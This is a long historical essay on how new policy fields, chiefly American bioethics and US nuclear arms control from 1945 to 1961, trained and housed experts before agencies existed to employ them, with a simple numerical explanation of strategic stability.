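# How New Policy Fields Build Expertise Before Institutions Exist to Employ It: Nuclear Arms Control, Climate, Cyber and AI Governance

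## The problem of training experts for jobs that do not exist

A policy field is a set of people and organisations that share a policy problem, know one another's work and can find employers willing to pay for that knowledge. Nuclear arms control, climate policy, cyber policy and AI governance are policy fields today, but in each of them people were working on the problem when there were still few employers to hire them for it. Arms control means limiting or managing weapons to make war less likely, whereas disarmament aims to remove them. AI governance is the study and making of rules, institutions and agreements for developing and using artificial intelligence.

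Students have little reason to spend years preparing for a job that nobody advertises, and ministers have little reason to create the job while nobody could fill it. A minister would also struggle to tell a good candidate from a bad one. Older fields solve this problem through employing institutions, which are standing bodies such as agencies, regulators, treaty secretariats or audit firms that hire people specifically for their expertise in the field. These institutions pay the experts, and their hiring choices show universities what to teach. Where no such institution exists, somebody else has to pay the experts and vouch for them.

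Founders of new fields usually combine several ways around this shortage of jobs. They borrow prestige from older subjects, so that a physicist or a philosopher speaks about the new problem with the authority of an established discipline. They look for incubation, in which a university, think tank or contractor houses and pays the experts until other employers appear. They look for private patrons, mostly foundations, some of which practise field-building, the deliberate spending on people, centres, courses and meetings to create or expand a field. They also use placement fellowships, which pay outsiders to work for a limited time inside government or a policy organisation, so that an office can try the expertise without creating a post.

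All of these arrangements have drawbacks. A host has its own priorities, a patron can lose interest, and a borrowed discipline brings its habits along. Three questions are therefore useful for any new field: who housed its experts, what served as a credential, and how much founder influence there was. A credential is whatever outsiders accept as proof of competence, such as a degree, a certificate, a security clearance, authorship of a well-known book, or a former post. Founder influence is the lasting effect of the first members' training and employers on which problems the field ranks as important. If arms controllers care most about strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first, the question is whether that priority comes from the nature of the bomb or from the people who first studied it.

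### When officials turn to experts

Political science has a well-worked account of what happens once a group of experts exists and officials begin to listen to it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of an issue of the journal *International Organization*, described such a group as an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members may come from quite different disciplines. They have four things in common:

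1. principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, drawn from their analysis of what produces the problem, about how possible policies lead to outcomes;
3. notions of validity, the group's own criteria for weighing and testing knowledge in its domain;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably in the belief that human welfare will gain.

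Uncertainty drives the process, because officials facing a complicated problem may not know what their own state's interest is or how to pursue it. They turn to specialists to explain how some physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it, since raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help them much. Haas adds that officials often ask for help only after a crisis breaks their office's habits. The specialists' interpretation of the problem can change what a government takes its interest to be, and it can outlast the crisis if they win positions in ministries and international secretariats. Emanuel Adler applied the scheme to nuclear arms control in the same issue.

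Some of the contributors expected leaders to follow credible technical advice, while others expected them to take only the advice that served goals they already had. John Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning, also in the issue, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas outside the political struggle.

Haas's account of epistemic communities does not explain how a field with no employers gets its first experts. He describes networks of specialists emerging as demand for their information arises, which assumes that somebody has already trained them. His definition also requires recognised expertise, and a new field lacks that recognition. An epistemic community looks more like something a young field may become after somebody has supported it for ten or twenty years.

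He does note that a professional's sympathy with a government agency's mission depends partly on the discipline they trained in and how specialised that training was. This bears directly on founder influence. If it holds for the staff of an established agency, it should hold more strongly where no agency exists yet and people have little beyond their training.

### A worked example: American bioethics

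Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, went from nothing to a place in nearly every American hospital in about thirty years.

Bioethics began in a gap left by American doctors, who had presumptive authority over medical ethics but did little with it as an organised profession. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) quotes the historian Robert Baker, who blames the American Medical Association for leaving each physician to interpret the profession's principles by personal conscience from 1903 through the 1970s.

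New machines then made the neglect a practical problem. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) describes how the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner developed a permanent shunt that allowed repeated dialysis and could keep kidney patients alive indefinitely. He had 17 outpatient places and far more candidates. In 1962 he gave the choice to a committee of a surgeon and lay people, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, who considered applicants' income, marital status and education. Critics called it the God Committee. Scribner understood that medicine could not answer the question of whom to save, but there was no other profession he could consult.

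The people who filled the gap came from other occupations. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher with a Harvard doctorate who disliked the philosophy he had met there, founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist. Callahan recalled in *The Hastings Center at 50* (2019) that it started on the second floor of his house, that neither man had run an organisation or raised money before, and that the word "bioethics" did not yet exist. Funders included John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded a second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

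The Hastings Center stayed out of universities because it feared losing its mix of disciplines, according to the encyclopaedia article *Bioethics Centers*, whereas the Kennedy Institute took faculty chairs and ran a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. Dozens more centres opened over the next thirty years, almost all of them inside universities. Affiliation with the Hastings Center could still serve as an informal credential. A philosopher who spent 1984 there as an associate wrote, in a reader's comment under Callahan's anniversary essay, that the affiliation alone gave people enough legitimacy and preparation to get job offers from medical schools.

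By then the government had already sought help with ethics. After journalists exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed Black men with untreated syphilis for some forty years, a national commission had to set out principles for research on human subjects. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of its Belmont Report (1978). With James Childress he also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became one of the most widely used texts in medical schools. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the parents of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, could have her respirator withdrawn, and it recommended ethics committees as an alternative to taking such cases to court. In 1983 a President's Commission encouraged hospitals to consider committees and printed a model bill for setting them up. In 1992 the body that accredits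 American hospitals began requiring them to have some mechanism for resolving ethical disputes.

Baker reports that 4.3 per cent of hospitals had an ethics committee in a 1983 survey and that 60 per cent had one by 1985. The two figures come from different surveys, and the first covered only hospitals with more than 200 beds. *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* (Hoffmann and Tarzian) gives figures from American Hospital Association surveys for both years. In those surveys the share still more than doubled, from 26 per cent to 60 per cent. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 per cent of the 372 hospitals that replied to its survey had an ethics programme.

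But committee seats were not jobs, and hospitals created much more demand for the field's language than for its specialists. Hoffmann and Tarzian report that many committee members had no formal training in bioethics or law, and in a study of committees in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, fewer than half included a bioethicist. Nobody licensed ethics consultants, and the field's professional society did not publish core competencies for them until 1998, well after most hospitals had committees.

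Medical schools, led by Penn State in the early 1970s, did hire philosophers and theologians to teach ethics. Baker reports that no responding school required a medical ethics course in 1972 and that 84 per cent did in 1984. But *Bioethics Education*, another encyclopaedia article, and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* date the 84 per cent to 1985 and describe it as the share of schools that taught "human values" in the first two years, a much looser standard than requiring an ethics course. *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools* reports a survey from 2022, to which only 39 per cent of schools replied.

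| Year | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Schools requiring a medical ethics course | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Schools teaching medical ethics in any form | 97 of 107 |
| 1974 | Schools requiring some of it | 6 of 107 |
| 1985 | Schools teaching "human values" in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | Schools with a separate, required ethics course | 43 of 127 |
| 2000 | Schools with a separate, required ethics course | 46 of 125 |
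| 2000 | Schools teaching ethics as part of a required course | 104 of 125 |
| 2022 | Schools with a mandatory introductory ethics course | 54 of 61 |

The change was large, but only about a third of schools had met the strict measure by 1989. Part of the reason was the same circular problem on the employer's side, as schools could not find enough trained teachers. According to *Bioethics Education*, this shortage held the courses back more than the years of argument between physicians and humanists over who should teach the subject.

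The founders' influence is easy to see here but harder to interpret. Schools that didn't require ethics teaching bought no ethics textbooks, so publishers had produced none. When the requirement arrived, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available, and a generation of students and committee members learned to reason from its four principles of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Beauchamp and Childress, two philosophically minded outsiders, had set the vocabulary doctors use to discuss their own conduct.

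Bioethics did not become the field that Callahan, arguably its founder, had wanted. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) compares his 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline" with what he wrote decades later. The essay asked for ethicists who understood the sociology, psychology and history of medicine as well as philosophy. In practice, philosophy, clinical medicine and law took over the field, and theology and history dropped out. The Hastings Center's journal for longer, more reflective work closed in 1974 after two volumes. Callahan later said it had been harder to raise money for the broad questions about what the new biology would do to society. When leading physicians and ethicists drew up a core curriculum in 1985, they could not agree to include access to health care or distributive justice. British and Australian educators did put the distribution of resources on their lists.

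Schütz attributes this partly to the 1973 essay's advice that ethicists start from the problems doctors and scientists believed they had. On this reading, the founders' employers and customers shaped the field more than the founders' intentions did.

### What worked in other young fields

Muehlhauser, who was drawing lessons for the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving), estimated that bioethics received $10 million to $20 million in early funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thought this money had probably played a major role in remaking medical ethics, and that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without it. He also thought the funders had been lucky.

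He chose cases based on how closely they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI, as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and whether helpful sources were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly. His studies of the other fields, including neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics and environmentalism, were quicker and, by his own account, more likely to contain errors.

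His main finding is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods for growing an academic field (workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres), and that these methods often work. Some of the better programmes created demand for experts as well as training them. Henry Manne, who built up the economic analysis of law in the United States, ran a fellowship that helped economists take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts. He also ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990 some 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. The John A. Hartford Foundation, which had spent $451 million on geriatrics by 2012, worked with grantees to get questions about elderly patients into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Large patrons are not necessary. American environmentalism grew mostly on small donations and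 still created jobs. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations employed 40 by 1975.

Two of the cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, went badly. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that future medicine can. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal, associated with Eric Drexler, for tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates of both went to the popular press before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged the scientists in neighbouring fields, cryobiologists and chemists respectively, from whom they might have drawn recruits and grants. The scientists retaliated. According to a history by a cryonics advocate, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.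 Drexler was largely shut out when the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative.

Muehlhauser suspects that these quarrels stunted both fields, but he is very unsure. He grants that a simpler explanation might account for everything, namely that it may never be possible to revive frozen people or build working assemblers.

### The fields that left no history

Choosing cases by the availability of sources biases the sample toward fields that lasted, because fields that fail early seldom attract historians. Suppose twenty young fields all hold conferences and fund fellowships, and five of them last. Anyone who studies only those five will find conferences and fellowships every time, and may conclude that these caused the success, even though the fifteen failed fields had them too. Studying survivors can show that a method is compatible with success, but not how often it succeeds.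 Cryonics and nanotechnology do little to correct this bias, since philanthropists kept both going for decades.

Arms control, climate, cyber and AI governance are all fields that survived, and this selection problem affects claims about founders as well as claims about funding. If several groups took up a new policy problem, each with its own idea of what matters, and officials hired only the group whose idea suited them, the resulting field's priorities would match its founders' training. Someone looking back would credit the founders for those priorities, even though officials had selected them through hiring.

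One partial remedy is to look at places where the same problem arose but the field did not develop. Baker does this for bioethics. European doctors faced the same disruptive inventions as American ones, but their medical societies had never given up authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated euthanasia practice with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision, and the British National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. European bioethicists remained in a secondary role. These countries differ from the United States in many other ways, including who pays for treatment, so the comparison cannot prove that the medical societies' authority made the difference. But it is consistent with the trouble that cryonics and nanotechnology ran into, where established scientists defended their authority, as American doctors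 had not done in medical ethics.

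## Nuclear arms control, 1945 to 1961: physicists and strategists before there was an agency

In 1945 nuclear weapons policy did not belong to any profession. Generals and diplomats had authority over wars and treaties, but few of them understood the new weapon, and the people who did were scientists and engineers whose wartime jobs were about to end. In 1961 the United States opened the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), its first institution to employ people to work on the subject. Most of the experts available by then had learned the subject while employed to do something else.

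### The atomic scientists, 1945 and 1946

In the autumn of 1945, scientists at the laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed associations to argue about what should happen to it. These soon merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which lived on dues and donations. Its members wanted civilians to run atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In Chicago, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), the study that applied Haas's scheme to arms control, cites many *Bulletin* articles from 1947 to 1956, several of them early versions of ideas that officials took up around 1960.

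Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, set up a board of outside consultants to advise the government on international control. It was made up of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the head of a public electricity authority and three company executives. Their report of March 1946 became the basis of the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations in June. Under the plan, the United States would hand its atomic weapons production to an international authority, and no other country would make such weapons. The negotiations failed. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Americans had taken the United Nations as their model without thinking much about what a body controlling weapons would have to do.

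After that there was little paid work in controlling the bomb and a great deal in building it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which the scientists had lobbied to create, came to employ many weapons designers. Senator Hubert Humphrey recounted in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, that the State Department handled disarmament through its bureau for international organisations until 1955. Most of the scientists went back to their universities.

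### RAND and the consulting professors

The US Air Force was the first to pay civilians full-time to think about nuclear war. Its research project, RAND, began inside Douglas Aircraft in 1946 and became a separate non-profit corporation in 1948. RAND hired mathematicians, physicists, economists and some political scientists. Herman Kahn, a physicist, joined in 1948. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician and mathematician, wrote two influential reports on how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers, and later missiles, before they left the ground.

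The client wanted to know how to arrange its forces and had no interest in limiting them, so this work was not arms control. The strategists came to that subject indirectly, through the problem of vulnerable forces. A force that an enemy can destroy in one blow gives that enemy a reason to strike, and some kinds of inspection or mutual limits might lower the danger, as Wohlstetter suggested in a 1959 article. RAND also hosted academics for short periods. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked on foreign aid in Washington, was there in 1958 and 1959 before he settled at Harvard.

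Physicists usually kept their professorships and worked as paid consultants. For a "summer study", a university gathered professors under contract for a few months to work on a military problem. Project Charles recruited twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study air defence. Adler notes that taking part in one of these studies, or wartime service at the MIT Radiation Laboratory or in the Manhattan Project, was a useful qualification for advising the government on science. This experience showed that a physicist had done secret technical work well and that others with the same background would vouch for them, but it did not require any knowledge of diplomacy or the Soviet Union.

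### Clearance

All of this work required a security clearance, which the government could revoke. In 1954 the AEC, under its chairman, Lewis Strauss, revoked the clearance of Oppenheimer, who had been the leading scientist among Acheson's consultants eight years earlier.

Saville Davis, managing editor of the *Christian Science Monitor*, described in *Daedalus* how security clearance limited public discussion of nuclear policy. Scientists who had seen secret material were wary of speaking in public, and those who had not could comment only in general terms because they could not keep up with the details that decided policy, such as whether inspection was feasible. President Eisenhower therefore heard about the bomb mainly from Strauss. In June 1957 Strauss brought the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to the White House to argue for continued testing, and the president was impressed.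 Davis thought that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had no other advice to compare with what they were hearing.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Within weeks Eisenhower had brought James Killian, the president of MIT, into the White House and enlarged the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Adler lists its 18 original members. At least eight had worked in the wartime laboratories, including Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and the chemist George Kistiakowsky, and none was an economist or a political scientist. According to Davis, by May 1958 the president was listening mainly to people who believed that an arms control agreement with proper safeguards would make the country safer. Davis acknowledged that this was an oversimplification, and he plainly sympathized with Killian's group. He wrote that Dulles respected the newcomers' science but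 did not change his opinion of the Russians.

PSAC membership became the field's best credential. Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, had been staff director of the Gaither committee, which studied in 1957 how to defend the country against nuclear attack. He concluded from its findings that no amount of defence would prevent enormous loss of life. He later wrote that he took up disarmament as a member of PSAC.

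Unlike Davis, Jerome Wiesner thought public debate was thin because hardly anybody had done research on arms control. In his foreword to the same issue of Daedalus, he pointed out that military secrets constantly leaked into newspapers and technical journals, while even the classified literature held little on arms limitation. If he was right, a security clearance mattered less for learning about arms control than for getting officials to listen.

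### Pugwash, Boston and Leo Szilard

Scientists who wanted to talk to their Soviet counterparts needed a host outside government. Cyrus Eaton, a rich American industrialist, paid for 22 scientists from ten countries, most of them physicists, to meet in July 1957 at his house in the Nova Scotia fishing village of Pugwash. They were responding to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had asked scientists to confer on the danger of nuclear war. The meetings continued under the village's name. Most participants were academics with secure posts, and they attended as individuals.

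Taking Eaton's money made the American participants fear for their reputations at home, because he liked to advertise both his connection with Pugwash and his friendship with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1960 Rabinowitch and two colleagues published a letter about scientists and Cyrus Eaton in the *Bulletin*. By then the American Academy was available as a more respectable sponsor. Boyd (2022), an archivist at the Academy, writes that Rabinowitch and the physicist Leo Szilard urged it in 1958 to take up the work, and that the Academy steered American participation in Pugwash from 1961.

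The Academy also ran a project on the technical problems of arms limitation from 1958 to 1962. John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, chaired the main committee, and Bernard Feld, an MIT physicist, chaired the one that did the work. The secretary was Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which did defence research. They belonged to a wider set of Boston-area discussion groups and seminars, which cost little because nearly everyone already had a salary from Harvard or MIT. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014), a doctoral thesis on these experts, traces arms control to the mixing of such local disarmament advocates with deterrence theorists. In a talk that year, announced as CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), Wilson also argued that the Boston circle disagreed about what "stability" meant, and that chance, in where people were and whom they knew,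 shaped the field's ideas as well as the weapons did.

Szilard was the outsider in this group, as he belonged to neither RAND nor the government. He had helped start the American bomb project, then turned to biology after the war. Adler credits him with anticipating much of the later arms control programme by about a decade, including staged reductions, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and concern about forces that could destroy the other side's weapons. He was also among the first to oppose missile defences.

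Szilard's letters show how an outsider's ideas circulated. By early 1960 he had written an article on how the two powers might live with the bomb, and he wanted to reach the members of a committee. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty sent him the names of six members and offered to pass copies to the other six, whom Doty didn't think Szilard knew. The MIT physicist Victor Weisskopf showed a draft to Gerald Holton, the editor of *Daedalus*. In May Holton wrote to Szilard, then a patient in a New York hospital, that it had deeply impressed him. The article appeared in the *Bulletin*, and the special issue on arms control summarised it in its bibliography, though Szilard was not among the issue's authors.

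The letters show that people with access read him, but not necessarily that he changed their minds, since several were reaching similar conclusions from their own work. He had no clearance or government post, so he depended on friends such as Doty, who sat on PSAC's panel on arms limitation, to take his proposals to people who could act on them.

### Geneva, 1958

Killian's scientists pressed in early 1958 for direct talks with Soviet scientists on whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. According to Davis, Dulles drafted the proposal letter at his house on a Sunday afternoon with an associate or two, cleared it with no other department, and got the president's approval by telephone. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 20 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the American side. The experts agreed on a worldwide network of control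 posts to detect explosions, and for a few months it seemed that scientists could settle a dispute that diplomats had been unable to resolve.

The agreement then began to break down because it rested on too little research. The AEC, which opposed a ban and had ample money, ran studies showing that underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had estimated. Killian had to announce that the first estimates had been too hopeful, and the Soviets refused to reopen the agreed report. Killian's group had no research funds of its own to check the AEC's findings or develop better instruments. Its members argued that the existing instruments were outdated and built for other purposes, but nobody had paid for new ones.

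The conference on preventing surprise attack went worse. It was due to open on 10 November, and Killian had a meeting with Dulles and the defence secretary tentatively scheduled for 25 September. According to Minshull (1958), *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, the main business was to decide whether the American delegation could discuss only methods of inspection or also limits on the forces themselves. William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defence, led the delegation, with Wiesner as its staff director and Kistiakowsky as a delegate. The talks ended on 18 December without agreement. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky later told Eisenhower that while the Americans were submitting papers on the value of inspection, he had privately come to think it hazardous. Inspectors would learn how American forces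 were deployed and protected, and if the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal.

Foster defended the talks in a conversation that the State Department recorded, saying they had yielded useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking and complete agreement among the five Western states. The talks also gave strategists and physicists a shared problem. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) attributed much of the recent change in thinking about arms control to the attention surprise attack was getting.

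Humphrey counted four arms control conferences between 1958 and mid-1960 and wrote that the United States had entered all of them in "various degrees of unpreparedness". The State Department had no funds or staff for studies. Policy went to a Committee of Principals, made up of the heads of five agencies and offices that seldom agreed. When the government did commission work, it got this:

- Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament from 1955 to 1958, had already set up eight task forces on inspection. Their reports never became public, and Humphrey saw little sign that they had affected policy.
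- In April 1959 officials commissioned two studies of test detection. The AEC was to find ways of hiding a nuclear test, and it had finished a series of experiments by the end of the year. The Defense Department was to find ways of improving detection, and it did not start until 1960, because two of its divisions spent months arguing over which should do the job.
- In the autumn of 1959 the secretary of state asked Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, to review disarmament policy with a temporary staff. The department judged his report useless in January 1960, a few days before it had to meet its allies, and began again from nothing.

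Humphrey was collecting arguments for a new agency, so he had good reason to pick out failures. But Fisk, who had led the American side at technical talks in Geneva, reached much the same conclusion. He told a Senate subcommittee in April 1960 that the Pentagon and the AEC could not "carry the burden both of maximizing and, simultaneously, minimizing arms".

### 1960: a handbook, a summer and three books

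The Boston groups had little to read, so they welcomed Holton's plan for a special issue. He wrote that nobody could have assembled such a set of papers a year earlier. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, provided the funding. On 20 and 21 May 1960, most of the contributors met privately at the Academy with about forty other people to go over the drafts. Wohlstetter attended, as did Paul Nitze, a former State Department planner, and William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist and the first chairman of the Federation of American Scientists.

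| Main employer in 1960 | Authors in the special issue |
|---|---|
| Harvard | Bowie (law and foreign affairs), Doty (chemistry), Kissinger (government), Schelling (economics), Sohn (law) |
| MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory | Brennan (mathematics), Feld (physics), Pool (political science), Wiesner (electronics) |
| Other universities and their laboratories | Boulding, Brown, Fox, Fromm, Larson, Teller, Wright |
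| *Christian Science Monitor* | Davis, Frye |
| RAND | Kahn |
| Ford Foundation | Barnett |
| US Senate | Humphrey |

Of the 21 authors, 16 worked for universities, and none held a full-time post in arms control. Several advised the government part-time. Brennan consulted on arms control for the Executive Office of the President, and Henry Kissinger had consulted for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's weapons evaluation group since 1956. Teller, who was sceptical of test bans, ran the Livermore weapons laboratory. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament, which was about as far from the group's central position as the editors were willing to go. Wilson has since disputed that such experts were independent of the weapons establishment, most recently in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

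In the summer and autumn of 1960 the Academy's project held a longer series of meetings at Endicott House, an MIT estate near Boston. According to *Endless Summer* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, the participants included Wiesner, Feld, Bethe, Weisskopf, Schelling, the lawyer Louis Sohn, Henry Rowen of RAND and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist. Physicists had worked for the military through similar meetings since the early 1950s, but these were about arms limitation and were hosted by a learned society.

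Three books published in 1961 then gave newcomers to the field something to study. *Strategy and Arms Control*, by Schelling and Halperin, was a 148-page account of ideas from the summer meetings. They wrote it at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, and the Twentieth Century Fund, a private research foundation, published it. They extended arms control beyond preventing war to include any military cooperation between potential enemies that would make a war less violent or less costly to prepare for, even if it removed no weapons. Brennan's *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security* was an enlarged version of the special issue. Adler reports that a printing of 20,000 copies sold out and that the publisher printed more. President Kennedy called the collection the "Bible" of the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control Projects*. Hedley Bull,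 an Australian who taught international relations at the London School of Economics, wrote the third book, *The Control of the Arms Race*, for the Institute for Strategic Studies, which had opened in London in 1958 with a Ford Foundation grant.

Students began to take up the subject as the books appeared. Two graduate students registered for Schelling's Harvard seminar on economics and national security in the spring of 1960, and fourteen took it the next year, according to university records cited in Collier's *Harvard. Course Outline and Readings for Economics and National Security. Schelling, 1960*. Fourteen was still a very small supply of trained people. At the California Institute of Technology, a Carnegie-funded programme had been studying the prospects for arms control since the summer of 1960, according to Engineering and Science's *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961).

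### The agency

Humphrey had chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee for several years, and in 1959 he tried four times to get money for arms control studies. He failed each time, partly because the Eisenhower administration gave him almost no support. On 4 February 1960 he introduced a bill for a National Peace Agency with its own budget and legal powers. It would coordinate policy between departments and do research, much of it under contract with private institutions. He wanted its director to answer to the president and, in important respects, to the secretary of state. The State Department would continue to handle negotiations.

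Kennedy had backed a similar idea as a senator, and after his election he asked John McCloy, a lawyer and banker who had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, to design an agency. George Bunn, a lawyer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, drafted much of the bill, which Kennedy signed on 26 September 1961. The new agency resembled Humphrey's plan in its research budget, its legal standing and its director, who answered to two superiors, but it also helped manage negotiations.

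The Act gave "arms control" and "disarmament" a single definition, which ran from verification and inspection through limits on weapons to their elimination. Inspection, which had dominated the experts' work since Geneva, came near the front of the list. Senators who disliked the word "disarmament" and campaigners who distrusted "arms control" could both vote for the same text. In Wilson's view, the experts built arms control into the new agency, and the wording partly supports this. But Congress did not have to make Schelling and Halperin's choice between limiting weapons and abolishing them.

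The existing community supplied more of the agency's ideas than of its leaders. Foster, the first director, had gained his experience of the subject by leading the delegation on surprise attack, and had kept in touch with the scientists since. In September 1960, while a vice-president of the Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation, he was corresponding with Szilard about a prospective meeting and exchanging views with Wiesner. His deputy, Adrian Fisher, was a lawyer who had worked for the AEC and the State Department. Bunn became general counsel. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, took charge of science and technology and later described the agency for other scientists in the Pugwash newsletter of October 1963. Long's successor, Herbert Scoville, came from the CIA and had attended the May 1960 conference.

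Others served the agency part-time. McCloy chaired its General Advisory Committee. The biologist Matthew Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Doty, who drew him into the subject, was a member. Wiesner had become Kennedy's science adviser, which gave the Boston circle more direct access to the president than ACDA had. The strategists mostly took government jobs elsewhere. Rowen and Nitze, who had both attended the May conference, joined the Pentagon in 1961.

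## Arms control after 1961: what the founders' training did to the field

Most of the experts who advised the Kennedy administration on nuclear weapons wanted arms control to produce strategic stability, the condition in which neither power gains by striking first. Understanding the idea requires only arithmetic. The advisers' students adopted the same aim. Historians still argue, at times bitterly, about whether the advisers settled on it because the weapons left them little choice or because of what they had studied and who paid them.

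### Who gains by striking first

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece. At first the missiles stand in the open in groups of four, and one warhead destroys a whole group. If A fires 25 missiles, it destroys all of B's missiles and has 75 left to threaten B's cities. B could do the same to A. Now suppose both sides move their missiles into concrete silos, far apart, where a warhead has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the one missile it is aimed at. If A fires all 100, about 70 of B's missiles survive and A has none left.

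| How both sides base their missiles | A fires first | B has left | A has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, four to a group | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| In separate silos | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| In separate silos, ten warheads on each missile | 50 | about 17 | 50 |

Exposed missiles are dangerous even to a side that wants peace. Suppose A's leaders rate the loss from being struck first at 100 and the loss from striking first at 5, since a few of B's missiles might escape. If they think B will attack with probability *p*, their expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking looks better once *p* passes 5 per cent. A misread radar screen could raise *p* that far. If silos protect B's missiles and raise A's loss from striking first to 95, *p* has to pass 95 per cent.

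A missile shield looks threatening for the same reason. Suppose again that each missile carries one warhead and sits in a silo, and that A has enough interceptors to stop 70 of them. If B attacks A's cities with all 100 of its missiles, 30 get through. If A attacks first, B has only 70 left to retaliate with, and the interceptors stop them all. The shield protects A completely only if A strikes first, and B's leaders can work that out. Interceptors that guard silos do less harm because they save weapons for retaliation.

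Putting ten warheads on each missile restores the advantage. A can then use half its missiles to aim five warheads at each enemy silo, leaving A with 50 missiles and its enemy with 17. Strategists disagreed for decades about how much such a lead matters, since the 17 missiles would still carry 170 warheads, enough to destroy A's largest cities.

### An economist's stability and an engineer's

Historians variously credit the idea of protected forces to Wohlstetter, Schelling and Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at RAND. Wohlstetter came to it by studying air bases. Schelling, who supplied much of the general theory, is remembered as a game theorist but trained in the late 1940s by building Keynesian models of national income.

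Economists use multiplier models to ask whether a small disturbance dies away or grows. If households spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, a dollar of new investment raises income by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, for a total of five dollars. In 1958 Schelling applied this kind of modelling to surprise attack. If a false alarm raises A's fear by ten points, and each side then responds to a rise in the other's fear with a rise half as large, the increases run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20 points across both sides. If each increase is larger than the last, fear climbs until one side fires. Protecting the missiles reduces how much one side's fear raises the other's.

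Wiesner was a control systems engineer who started from the idea of feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. According to the announcement of Wilson's 2014 talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the strategists preferred the static stability of deterrence, while Wiesner proposed to stabilize the arms race itself through comprehensive controls and long-term correction.

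A government could achieve the strategists' version without talking to its enemy, by digging silos and building submarines, and the United States did both in the early 1960s. Wiesner's version would have created far more jobs in arms control, because it required people to measure the forces on both sides year after year and negotiate corrections.

An earlier proposal had given politics a larger role. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes a State Department committee led by Oppenheimer that proposed in the early 1950s to limit the American and Soviet arsenals so that neither side had to fear a knock-out blow. The committee also wanted officials to explain to Americans and their allies why nuclear superiority could not keep them safe for long, and to use diplomacy to learn what Soviet leaders intended.

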